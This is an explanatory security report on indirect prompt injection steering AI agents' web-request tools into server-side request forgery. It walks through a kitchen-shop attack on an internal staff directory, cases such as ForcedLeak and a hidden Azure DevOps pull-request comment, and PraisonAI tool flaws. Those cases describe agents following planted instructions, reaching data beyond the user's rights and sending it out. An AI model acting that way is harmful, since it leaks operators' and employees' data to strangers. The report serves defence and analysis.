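# How prompt injection makes an AI agent's web-request tool read internal services

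## Background: agents, web requests and services that trust the local network

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until a task is done. Many agents can send web requests, for example to open a page that a customer has asked about, look up a price or download a manual. This report uses "request tool" for the function that sends these requests, which different products call fetch, crawl, search or download.

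Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it is in something the agent reads, such as a web page, a product review or a file. The damage mostly stays in the conversation if the target is a plain chatbot, but if it is an agent with a request tool, the attacker gains some influence over where a machine inside a private network sends its requests. That network usually holds admin panels, databases and small JSON services (services that return data as structured text for other programs). Many of these accept requests from anyone who can reach them, because their builders assumed that no outsider could. The result is server-side request forgery, a fairly old web vulnerability, carried out through a language model.

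### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". When a task needs something from outside the model, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Ordinary code then reads the call and runs the tool.

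In each turn of the loop, the developer's application sends the model its context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's message, a description of each available tool, and the results of earlier tool calls. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the application extracts the parameters, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, also with the code running on the application's side, so the arrangement is not specific to one vendor. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study of data leaks from agents, uses the research name for the cycle, the ReAct (reasoning and acting) loop. The model writes some intermediate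 reasoning, makes a call, waits for the result and uses it to decide the next step.

The result of a tool call goes into the same context as the developer's instructions and the user's question. Lan and colleagues call this "context flattening", because it puts a fetched page on the same level as text that should have far more authority over the agent.

An agent's web request comes from the machine that runs the request tool. Suppose a customer uses a phone to ask a question in a shop's chat window. The model runs in a provider's data centre, and the request tool runs on the shop's application server. When the model emits a call containing a web address, the shop's server opens the connection. The request carries that server's address as its sender and can reach whatever that server can reach. Neither the customer's phone nor the computer of an attacker who planted the text that led to the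 call takes part in sending the request. According to OpenAI's *Functions*, developers can run the tool's code in an application server, a worker process or any other environment they control. The services a request can reach depend on which of these environments sends it.

One exception is the tools that Anthropic runs itself, including one that fetches web pages. Requests from these tools start in Anthropic's infrastructure, so an address that means "this machine" refers to one of Anthropic's machines, and the tool can't reach the shop's internal services. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that developers write and run themselves. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop is another exception, because the tool runs on the user's own machine and can reach whatever services the programmer has left running.

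The model receives the tool's description and results, but never its code. A parameter that accepts a web address appears the same in that description whether the tool runs in an isolated container or on the same network as the payroll database. A model may well identify some addresses as internal by their form, but it has no map of the network to show what an unfamiliar host name refers to.

### Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy

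In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request of the attacker's choosing to a place the attacker cannot reach directly. PortSwigger's *Server-side request forgery (SSRF)*, a tutorial from a company that makes security-testing software, gives the example of a shopping site that checks whether an item is in stock. The customer's browser sends the site the address of a stock service, and the site's server fetches that address and returns the answer. If an attacker substitutes an address on the server itself, the server returns its own admin page. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a textbook chapter, describes a site that lets users upload a document by giving a link. The attacker links to an internal store of credentials, the server saves the file to the attacker's account, and the attacker downloads it later.

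In both cases the server fetches an address that somebody gives it, as its programmers intended, and no language model is involved. An agent with a request tool has the same feature, except that the address comes through the model's output.

MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classifies SSRF as a type of unintended proxy or intermediary. Security people mostly know this broader class by an older name, the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it on their behalf.

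The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. It also let any user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

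Hardy then explains why the obvious fixes work badly. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some users have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files are sensitive too, and somebody would have to add each new one to the list. Lists of forbidden web addresses have the same problem. Hardy attributes the flaw to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence it holds, with no way to specify which it is using for a given write. He favours using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it, so that a user's output could go only where that user was already entitled to write.

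For an agent, that authority is its position on the network. The operator may have put the agent on a machine to fetch product pages, but if a stranger's text supplies a different address, the request goes there with all of the machine's network access. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) apply Hardy's term to the model itself, which relays an address that the attacker wrote. They also insist that the vulnerability usually comes from a component that accepts any address, not from the model, which gives the attacker a way to reach that component.

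Lan and colleagues distinguish an agent from the compiler in the older confused deputy case. The compiler could not keep apart the two parties it acted for, whereas an agent can mistake what its one legitimate user wanted, because it cannot reliably separate the user's request to open a page from an instruction inside the page. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a classical confused deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", because it only predicts the next piece of text and does not handle data and instructions separately. He therefore advises designers to limit what the system can do rather than hope for a cure.

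That argument is persuasive about the model, but it does not apply to the request tool, which is ordinary code and can refuse a destination as reliably as any other code. Someone entirely pessimistic about preventing prompt injection can therefore still think this particular attack has a fix.

Lan and colleagues also claim that SSRF through a model is more powerful than the classical kind, because the attacker can describe the desired behaviour in plain language without knowing parameter formats. This seems right about the tool call but less right about the target, because reading an internal service still requires somebody to name an address that exists. In Lan and colleagues' own attack, the agent sends secrets from its context to a server the attacker owns, so the attacker already knows the address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's attacker wrote out the full address in every scenario they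 tested, and they note that the model did not compose it.

### Why internal services answer

An internal service is a web service whose builders expected callers only from the same machine or a private network. Such services rely on loopback and private addresses. A machine uses a loopback address to reach itself, usually 127.0.0.1, which is usually named localhost. A service that listens only on the loopback address accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A private address, such as one that begins with 192.168, is valid only inside a local or company network, and the public internet does not carry traffic to it.

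Both arrangements keep strangers from connecting directly. The trouble starts when developers conclude from this, often without noticing, that anyone who connects must be trusted and that a login would be a nuisance.

PortSwigger gives several reasons why applications trust requests from the local machine. Sometimes the access check sits in a separate component in front of the application, and requests from the server itself bypass it, though nobody chose to trust them. Sometimes the trust is deliberate, and the application opens its admin functions to anyone on the machine so that an administrator who has lost the password can get back in, assuming that only an administrator would be there. The admin interface may also listen on a port that users cannot reach from outside, which the developers consider enough protection.

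Services elsewhere on the private network tend to be even less secure. The University of Wisconsin–Madison chapter describes an internal database full of security and configuration data. Its authentication was switched off because the firewall and network segmentation were supposed to keep unauthorised users out. If an internal service requires credentials, the calling server may attach them automatically, which matters more for the defences than for the basic mechanism.

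A firewall does little to stop a forged request sent from inside the network. MITRE notes that the request appears to come from the server, so it can pass access controls that would have stopped the attacker. For example, a rule that lets the application server reach the staff database compares addresses and ports, which don't show that a stranger's review prompted the request.

An attacker can't see the internal network from outside, but can often guess where to send requests because services follow common conventions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian assume an attacker who has no inside information and guesses administrative paths from common naming habits. They regard this as typical of SSRF, where attackers count on default ports and standard deployments. The assumption is reasonable because developers follow the defaults of their frameworks and choose routes that are easy to remember, such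 as one that lists users under an admin prefix, which also makes them easy to guess. A service with an unusual name on an unusual port is harder to find, but that protection depends on luck and is not access control.

A web page might display only a name and perhaps a job title, but the JSON service behind it often returns the whole record and leaves the page to pick out the fields it wants. An agent that reads the service directly gets every field, in a format that language models handle easily. In TicketOracle, the test application that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built, the admin service returns user records that include addresses and phone numbers.

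A well-known internal target is the metadata service, a cloud provider's local address from which a virtual machine reads its settings and sometimes its credentials. In 2019, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison chapter, an attacker got past a misconfigured web application firewall at the American bank Capital One and caused a server to request credentials from the metadata service of Amazon's cloud. The attacker used those credentials to obtain personal and financial information on over 100 million people. The metadata service attracts attackers because its address is standard, so they don't have to guess it. Blocking that address does not protect other internal services, such as an admin panel on another port. If a database or staff list is unprotected, an attacker can read its data with one request, without first obtaining credentials.

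### Four steps and a product

In an invented example, a shop that sells kitchen equipment runs a support agent on one of its servers. The agent has a tool that returns customer reviews of a product and a web-request tool that opens manufacturers' pages and manuals. The same server runs a staff directory, a small JSON service that listens on the loopback address and supplies the phone list on the company's intranet. It requires no login, and one request returns every employee's name, email address, mobile number and manager. The attacker is a member of the public who can post a review.

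1. The instruction enters. The attacker posts a review of a kettle, and part of the review is addressed to the agent and directs it to the staff directory. When a customer asks what people think of the kettle, the review tool puts this text into the context.
2. The model issues the call. In place of a summary of the reviews, or on the way to one, the model emits a tool call that contains the directory's address.
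3. The request reaches the service. The tool's code runs on the shop's server, where the loopback address leads to the directory, and the directory returns its records.
4. The data returns. The records enter the context as a tool result, and the agent includes them in its answer. If the customer who asked about the kettle is also the person who wrote the review, the attacker now has them.

The return path is the route the data takes from the service to the attacker. In this example, it is the chat window, which the shop opened to the public on purpose.

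Lan and colleagues divide their attack into five stages, counting the arrival of a link and the inclusion of its content in the context as separate stages. None of the five corresponds to the third step above, because their agent contacts the attacker's server directly and no internal service has to respond. For attacks that read internal services, that step should be listed separately, because ordinary code and network rules can interrupt the attack there.

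Write E for the event that the instruction enters the context, C for the model's issuing the call, S for the request's reaching the service and getting a response, and D for the data's arrival with the attacker. The probability of a successful read is then

P(read) = P(E) × P(C | E) × P(S | E, C) × P(D | E, C, S)

where the bar means "given that". This is just the chain rule of probability, and it does not require the steps to be independent of one another. A wrong guess at the directory's address counts as a failure at S, as does a tool that refuses to contact the loopback address.

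Suppose the four factors for the kitchen shop are 0.9, 0.5, 1 and 0.8, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.36. The shop then gives its request tool an address check, which is code that decides whether the tool may contact a given destination. If the check never lets a loopback address through, the third factor becomes zero and so does the product, however likely the model is to follow injected instructions. An egress control, a network rule on where a program may send traffic, has the same effect if it covers the path the request takes. A rule at the edge of the company's network would miss a request that never leaves the machine.

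If a shop instead leaves the tool alone and switches to a model that obeys planted instructions a tenth as often, the second factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the product falls to 0.036. However, a review stays on the site, and attackers can write more of them. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 84 per cent when p is 0.036 and n is fifty. Real attempts are not independent. A given wording may fail on a given model all fifty times, and an attacker who learns from the failures may need far fewer attempts. The figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why making a factor small protects the shop much less than making it zero.

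The formula also helps interpret experiments. When researchers plant the text themselves and leave the request tool unrestricted, they set the first and third factors at or near one. Their success rates then mostly measure the model's behaviour. The product of the factors is different for an operator whose tool refuses internal addresses.

The formula covers one source of planted instructions and one target. The kitchen shop's agent may also read e-mails and attached files, so a filter that removes every planted instruction from reviews brings the first factor to zero only for reviews. A request tool that refuses to contact internal services blocks the attack whichever source the instruction comes from, provided that the agent has no other tool that can send a request.

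It also describes a read. A blind request is a forged request whose response the attacker never sees. It needs only the first three steps, and its side effects still occur. If the staff directory also deleted an entry whenever a program requested a certain address, closing the return path would keep the phone numbers secret but would not stop the deletion.

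## How instructions in fetched content reach the request tool

The attacker in the kitchen shop example can post a review but can't call a tool. The review still leads to a web request because the model reads instructions and data in the same form and writes the request itself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this route. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can write the text an application retrieves can influence the model, without an account on the application or any connection to it.

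"Not what you've signed up for" demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built for the study with OpenAI's GPT-4. One test tool sent a GET request, the kind a browser uses to read a page, to any address the model supplied, and returned the response. The paper describes a hijacked model fetching new instructions from the attacker's external server. The model only has to supply a different address to reach an internal service, such as a staff directory.

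### Why the context has no reliable boundary

The application labels each part of the context as the developer's instructions, the user's message or a tool result. It then turns everything, including the labels, into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence. Training teaches the model to obey text under some labels and to treat text under others as material to work on. The model usually does this, but no code enforces it.

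Unlike a database, a language model has no separate channel for data. A programmer can send a database a command and, separately, the values that a stranger typed into a form, and the database will not run those values as a command, whatever they contain.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in fetched text, so training a model to ignore all of them would not solve the problem. A coding agent has to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation, and a support agent has to do roughly what a ticket asks. An instruction is illegitimate when the user would not want the agent to follow it, and its wording doesn't always show that. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, had a similar difficulty when they searched public web pages for phrases typical of prompt injection. Of 31,206 matches, only 15,387 were instructions to a model.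 The others included tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers had to use the surrounding text, and sometimes the rendered page, to tell them apart.

To mark fetched text more clearly, developers can use spotlighting, which Microsoft recommends. It wraps untrusted content in delimiters so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. But the delimiters are also text that the model has to interpret, so the model is less likely to follow instructions in the fetched content but still might.

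Delimiters also help only where a developer remembers to add them. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes an omission in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where teams store code and review changes to it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. One of the server's tools fetches pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description by the contributor. The tools for wiki pages and build logs wrapped their output in delimiters, but the pull request tool returned the description without them, and still did on 21 July 2026.

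### From a planted sentence to a tool call

After the review tool returns the kettle reviews, the model will probably write a summary of them, but the planted sentence raises the chance that it makes a tool call instead. If it does, it writes the name of the request tool and then copies the address from the review.

It is normal for an agent with a request tool to copy addresses out of fetched text. If the customer wants the kettle's manual and the manufacturer's page links to it, the model copies that link the same way it would copy an injected address. Both calls have a valid tool name and a well-formed address, and usually no field records which part of the context supplied the address, so both pass a format check. To tell them apart, the application has to examine the destination or keep its own record of where each address came from.

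Greshake and colleagues observed that a model may work out the intermediate steps itself when the planted text only defines a goal. They also describe a staged attack, in which a short instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from another source. In the kitchen shop, the review could contain only a reason to open an ordinary public page, and that page would supply the internal address. A moderator who read the review would find a link but no mention of the staff directory, and the attacker could change the linked page after the moderator approved the review.

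### Who can write into the context

The operator of a website can put anything in the body of a page, and anyone whose comments or listings the site publishes can do the same within limits. A user who asks an agent to read the page usually doesn't look at it. Looking might not reveal the instructions anyway, because styling can hide text from people but leave it readable by software. Greshake and colleagues found that text the user could not see on the current page still influenced the model in the Bing Chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. About 70 per cent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places that a browser does not display, such as comments in the page's code, metadata and response headers (technical information that a web server sends with a page).

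Whether hidden text enters the model's context depends on how the request tool prepares the page. A tool that returns the raw HTML includes every comment. One that extracts plain text drops the comments but may keep a paragraph hidden by the page's styling, because the tool would have to apply the styling as a browser does to determine what is visible. Text in a response header reaches the model only if the tool returns headers.

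A page's title and description can enter the model's context before the model opens any page. When a link appears in a conversation, many chat applications fetch the page to build a preview, and they may add its title, description and perhaps its opening lines to the context. The page's owner controls all of this text. The user may see the title on a small card, but the description often comes from metadata that the page itself doesn't display. Lan and colleagues planted instructions in such previews, and in most runs their agent sent out the secrets.

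Telling the model to be careful about which links it opens does not help with link previews, because the application loads them. The preview loader also sends web requests from the operator's network. If it doesn't check addresses, a person can cause a forged request by pasting an internal address into the chat, without the model deciding anything.

The public can submit text through reviews, support tickets and contact forms, and an agent may read it weeks later on behalf of someone else. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises a case known as ForcedLeak, in which an attacker used a public web form to send a sales enquiry containing instructions to a company that kept its customer records with Salesforce. The enquiry was saved as a record in the database. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process it, the agent followed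 the instructions, looked up sensitive records and sent them out in the address of an image. The employee could have read the enquiry first, but people use the agent to avoid reading such records themselves.

Azure DevOps leaves HTML comments out of the web page a reviewer sees, but its API returns them in full. Manifold Security, which found the unwrapped pull request descriptions, hid its instructions in such a comment, so even a careful reader would have missed them. When the reviewer asked an agent to examine the change, the agent started a job in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the contributor had no right to open, and posted the contents on the pull request, where the contributor could read them. Manifold got this result with two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

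According to The Hacker News, the attack also required a reviewer with wider access than the contributor and an agent that ran its tools without asking for approval. A reviewer who had to approve each call might have questioned why a code review needed a job in another project. The agent reached the wiki through its ordinary DevOps tools, with the reviewer's permissions, so this was a confused deputy attack but not SSRF. An agent with a request tool would read the same hidden comment and could likewise send a request to an internal address.

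Programmers' agents also read material that strangers publish for other programmers. In DockerDash, another case that Help Net Security summarises, an attacker published a package with instructions in its metadata for Docker, a system that distributes programs together with everything they need to run. When Docker's assistant, Gordon, inspected the package, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. In ContextCrush, the instructions came from a poisoned documentation library. The agent copied local files to a place the attacker could read, while the developer saw only normal help with the code.

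Tool descriptions are also part of the model's context, and whoever publishes a tool writes its description. Security researchers call a description that contains instructions serving an attacker "tool poisoning". A user who installs a tool may never read the description that the model receives. OX Security, which sells protection against suspicious components, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 22 per cent of the MCP servers that the company flagged as suspicious.

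An attacker can put instructions in log entries, which are easy to overlook as an entry point because people think of a log as something their own software writes. A web server typically records the path each visitor requested and the browser name the visitor's program supplied, and a visitor can put any text in either. The server often logs a request even if it refuses to answer it, so the attacker needs no account. Build logs, which record what happened when software was compiled and tested, can contain output from an outside contributor's code, and Microsoft's server for Azure DevOps treats them as external content. An engineer who asks an agent why the site failed overnight may not see the injected instructions, because they read the agent's explanation and perhaps a few of the several thousand log lines behind it.

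Users can also paste injected instructions into the chat themselves. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website adds an instruction to whatever a visitor copies from it, which the visitor then pastes into a chatbot. The user can see the addition but may not reread a long passage before sending it. The application receives the instruction as part of the user's own message, so a defence that marks only tool results as untrusted will miss it.

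### What field studies have found

Khodayari and colleagues measured how often injections appear on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They checked every page and its headers for 3,963 variants of phrases from published attacks, which they generated by substituting synonyms. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, so roughly one page in 124,000 contained an injection. Their overall total of 15,387 also includes injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They searched those services directly for the phrases, so these additional cases don't help estimate how common injections are.

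Site operators planted 80.6 per cent of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. More than half of these were in response headers, where the researchers counted every match as genuine without further review. Contributors of hosted content, such as job postings, accounted for 17.6 per cent. Comments and other user interactions accounted for the remaining 1.8 per cent, or 220 injections on 127 pages. A planted kettle review would probably belong to this last group.

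Many of the operators seem annoyed with automated visitors. Fifty-four templates cover 95 per cent of the cases, and the most common is an instruction to output random numbers. Others contain a request for a story on some topic, a claim that a site is the only trustworthy source, or a ban on AI systems using the page. None of the ten most widespread templates includes an instruction to visit an internal address. When the researchers tested 13 models on injected pages, compliance never exceeded 8 per cent.

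In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint reported ten prompt injection payloads found on live web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes five of them. One is meant to stop the model from answering questions about the page, and another to make it credit a named consultant and recommend his services. The other three are meant to make an agent delete files, reveal a secret key, and pay $5,000 through a PayPal link. The payment instructions include the exact amount and every step, which Forcepoint's researcher took as a sign that the author meant them for immediate use. None of the five contains instructions to send a request to an internal service.

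SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that Google also studied Common Crawl and found 32 per cent more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. The article does not give the number of attempts behind that percentage, and it notes that the best-known attacks are still demonstrations by researchers.

These studies show that people plant instructions for models on real pages, and that some are meant to do damage. They are weak evidence about whether attackers also use such instructions for SSRF. A search for stock phrases misses an instruction that politely tells the agent where to find more product information. Public archives also leave out the tickets, customer records and logs where an attacker targeting a particular company would put the text. Internal addresses differ between companies, so attackers have less reason to spread them across the public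 web than a payment link, which works the same for every agent that can pay.

### Instructions passed from one agent to another

Some systems divide a job among several agents. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for such systems that Google introduced in April 2025. A client agent writes a task and sends it to a remote agent, which works on it and returns a result. During the task, the two can exchange messages, intermediate answers and instructions from the user.

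An agent may build the messages it sends to other agents from anything in its context, including a stranger's review. The user typically sees only the final answer. The A2A protocol lets agents authenticate each other, which proves which agent sent a message but not who first wrote the text in it. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, points out that the protocol's design hides a remote agent's internal state, so the client cannot verify what that agent does with the data it receives.

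Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, argues that attackers can exploit the trust between AI agents. The Russian technology site iXBT describes his work in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP"). In his scenario, an agent reads a planted instruction and passes it to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent carries it out because it trusts other agents inside the company, although it might have refused the same instruction from an outsider. If the second agent's tools accept any address, this can lead to SSRF. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one communication protocol and exploits the trust built into another.

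According to iXBT, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that this is essentially a form of prompt injection. He seems right about the mechanism, because the second agent receives a stranger's instruction as text in its context, as in other indirect injections. Greshake and colleagues had also anticipated the relay in 2023. They described an e-mail assistant that reads a malicious message and forwards it to other people, and a model that writes an injection into memory it shares with other applications.

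Mohiuddin could still be right that the relay makes an attack more likely to succeed. Let r be the probability that the first agent passes the instruction on, c the probability that the second agent obeys it when it comes from the first agent, and d the probability that the second agent obeys the same text when it comes straight from an outsider. The relay succeeds with probability r × c. If the attacker can reach the second agent directly, the relay improves the attacker's chances only if r × c is greater than d. With invented values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, r × c is 0.18, which is greater than 0.1. If the second agent accepts messages only from other agents, the relay gives the attacker a way in that wouldn't otherwise exist, even if the second agent isn't especially trusting.

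According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, five organisations fixed MCP servers that sent requests to addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led. The fixes followed reports by Mohiuddin. The organisations were Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's public advisory credits Mohiuddin with finding the flaw in its MCP Toolbox for Databases, which also followed redirects without restriction, but the account of JPMorgan's fix comes from Mohiuddin himself. The fixes do not show how often relays succeed.

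In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, and the five fixes support his prediction. But the mistake is in the request tool, and an attacker can exploit it through any agent that calls the tool, whether the instruction came from another agent or from a page the agent fetched itself. Where the instruction came from matters mainly to someone investigating an attack afterwards. If one agent passed it to another, the second agent's records may show only a task from a trusted agent, while the review that started the attack appears in the records of the first agent, which another company may run.

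## Request tools that accept internal addresses by default

A search tool normally sends the model's query to a search engine that the operator has chosen. The search tool in PraisonAI, an open-source Python framework for building agents, let the model choose the search engine's address as well as the query. It would contact any address the model supplied, including a loopback or private one. GitLab's *GHSA-4pcv-mg8v-vrgf* (18 June 2026), an entry in a database of software package flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.6.61 as affected. The flaw is CVE-2026-57143 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

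Three design choices caused the vulnerability. The framework exposed to the model a setting that the operator should have controlled, gave agents the tool by default, and had no code to check the address. Each choice is easy to make and does much less harm without the other two.

### A setting that became a parameter

PraisonAI's tool can use SearXNG, an open-source search engine that people run on their own machines. A SearXNG server sends each query to public engines such as Google and Bing and collects the results. The tool needs the server's address, so its function takes an optional `searxng_url` parameter along with the query and the maximum number of results.

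OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3530* (2026), the full advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces the code that picks the address. The general search function, `search_web`, uses the address in the call if there is one. Otherwise it reads an environment variable, which the operator sets outside the program. If the variable is empty, it uses a port on the loopback address. Setting the variable did not protect the operator, because an address in the call took precedence.

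This order makes sense for a human programmer, because someone who names a server in a handwritten call probably wants that server. The problem comes from how the framework turns functions into tools. Writing a tool description for every function is tedious, so PraisonAI has a schema generator, which reads a function's parameters and produces the description, or schema. The generator included every parameter except a few with a purely technical role in Python, such as the reference to the object that a method belongs to.

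A programmer would see `searxng_url` as configuration, but the schema presented it as a field for the model to fill in, like the query. A Python parameter list does not normally record who should set each value, so the schema generator could not distinguish the two. To keep the model from setting the URL, the developers would have had to mark the parameter as private or keep the setting out of the function.

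Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The parameter is optional, and a model looking up a kettle's wattage leaves it empty, so the tool works as intended. The exposed parameter matters only when something in the context leads the model to fill it in.

Other software connects agents to the same search engine without this problem. In the agent framework Agno, the developer supplies the server's address when creating the tool, before the model makes any call. Glama's *Search Tool*, a documentation page in a directory of MCP servers, describes a tool that reads the address from an environment variable. A separate file lists the only three parameters the model can set: the query, a time range and a level of content filtering. A planted instruction could still change what the tool searches for, but none of these parameters would let it change where the request goes. The same server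 also has a web tool, which would need to be examined separately.

Exposing the address can do harm even if the tool refuses every internal destination. An attacker could name their own public server as the search engine, and a check that looks only for internal destinations would let the request through. The server would receive the agent's queries, which might include a customer's details, and could return invented results containing further instructions.

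### A tool that nobody selected

According to OSV, `search_web` was in PraisonAI's default tool profile. The framework's *Bot Default Tools* documentation explains that a bot, meaning an agent that people talk to through a chat service, automatically receives more than 20 tools unless its developer lists tools explicitly. The automatic set includes `search_web` and a page-fetching tool named `web_crawl`. In one pair of examples, PraisonAI labels the explicit list "Development" and the automatic set "Production", with the advice to "trust smart defaults". That seems backwards, since strangers are more likely to write into the context of a bot in production.

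An SSRF flaw in a tool affects more agents if the tool is included by default. Suppose that 1,000 shops run bots on the framework and 50 of them need web search. If the search tool is optional, the flaw affects those 50 shops, whose operators at least know that they have a search tool. If it is a default and nobody changes the list, the flaw affects all 1,000, and most of those operators have no reason to read an advisory about searching. Including the tool by default does not create the flaw, however. If the search server's address is fixed, the worst that a default search tool does is bring more untrusted text into the context.

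The flaw in the function is beyond doubt, but it is less certain than the advisory suggests how many default installations would have sent the request after a single planted instruction. The advisory concludes that an attack needed no misconfiguration. According to *Web Search* in PraisonAI's documentation, however, `search_web` tries five search providers in turn, moving to the next when one fails, and SearXNG comes last. If every call follows that order, a planted address takes effect only when the other four providers are missing or have failed. One of them, DuckDuckGo, needs an extra package but no key, so many installations probably have it. A separate function, `searxng_search`, goes straight to the address. OSV's summary counts both functions among the defaults, but the line of code it cites supports this only for `search_web`.

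### An address that no code checked

The tool passed the address to Requests, a widely used Python library, without checking the protocol, machine or port. Requests rejected anything that was not a web address, such as a local file path, but this was a side effect of its design rather than a precaution by PraisonAI's developers. The tool then added its usual search fields to the end of the address, so an attacker could still choose the machine, port and path. The internal service would receive a few extra fields about search engines and content filtering, but many services ignore fields they do not recognise.

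A missing address check does little harm if only the operator can set the address, because the operator already controls the machine and may well want the tool to contact an internal server. PraisonAI's built-in default is itself a loopback address, because it assumes that SearXNG runs beside the agent. Refusing all internal addresses would have broken this setup. The tool would have had to accept a loopback address from the operator but refuse one from the model, which it could not do once both arrived through the same variable. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with its two sources of authority. Removing the parameter from the schema avoids the conflict, because every address in that variable then comes from the operator.

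An exposed parameter and a missing check are enough for SSRF in any agent that has the tool. The default extends the flaw to agents whose operators never chose the tool. Imagine that the kitchen shop builds its support bot with PraisonAI and writes instructions but specifies no tools, so the bot gets the search and crawl tools by default. The bot crawls the kettle reviews on the shop's public website and reads a planted sentence telling it to search again, with the staff directory's address as the search server. The search tool sends the request from the shop's own machine and tries to parse the directory's reply as a list of search results.

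### Tools that have to take an address from the model

The crawl tool in that example had a separate flaw. For the tool to open pages, the model must be able to give it a page's address, so the developer cannot hide the address from the model as they can with a search server. The protection has to come from a check in the tool or from the network around it.

Two advisories from 10 April 2026 concern `web_crawl`, and version 1.5.128 fixed both flaws. OSV's *GHSA-8f4v-xfm9-3244* (2026) covers CVE-2026-40150, the lack of any check in the whole function. GCVE's *GHSA-QQ9R-63F6-V542* (2026), from another vulnerability database, covers CVE-2026-40160, a flaw in one of the ways the function fetches a page. The function can use Tavily, an online service that requires a key, or Crawl4AI, a package that the operator installs separately. If neither is available, it opens the address directly from the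 operator's machine with the Python library httpx.

A fresh installation has no Tavily key and no Crawl4AI, so a new user gets the fallback. If httpx is also missing, the function uses Python's built-in web library, which can open files on the local disk as well. The crawl tool can therefore access more on an installation with fewer packages. Developers can easily make this mistake because they add fallbacks to keep a program working and may not compare what each one can access.

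GCVE lists installations with Tavily or Crawl4AI as unaffected only "through this path". Tavily fetches pages from its own machines, so it cannot reach the operator's internal services. But Crawl4AI normally runs on the operator's machine, and the code in OSV's advisory also passes addresses to it unchecked. An operator who read only the advisory about the fallback might have wrongly concluded that installing Crawl4AI solved the problem.

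The advisories disagree about how widely `web_crawl` was available to agents. OSV lists it under a "researcher" profile and cites a line of the source code, while the June advisory on the search tool cites the same line number for the default profile. The code may have changed between April and June. The documentation lists both tools among those that bots receive automatically.

PraisonAI's file downloader had the same weakness slightly earlier. OSV's *GHSA-44c2-3rw4-5gvh* (2026), published on 1 April, describes CVE-2026-34954 in `download_file`, which was fixed in version 1.5.95. The function checked the save path but not the URL it fetched from. It saves the response to disk, so an agent needs a further step to read it. The advisory's test also turns on automatic approval of tool calls, which suggests that the tool normally waits for a person's approval. That wait gives the user a chance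 to notice a strange address.

By the time of the crawl advisories, `download_file` had an address check. GCVE reports that `download_file` refused a cloud metadata address that the crawl tool fetched. The advisory recommends moving the check into a shared function that both tools can call, but the search tool remained vulnerable until version 1.6.61. The project therefore fixed the same mistake in three tools at three different times. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-55523*, the April fix to the crawl tool was incomplete, and the tool needed another in version 1.6.58. A shared function would have made the fixes easier, but a developer would still have needed to recognise that a search tool sends requests to an address the model can set.

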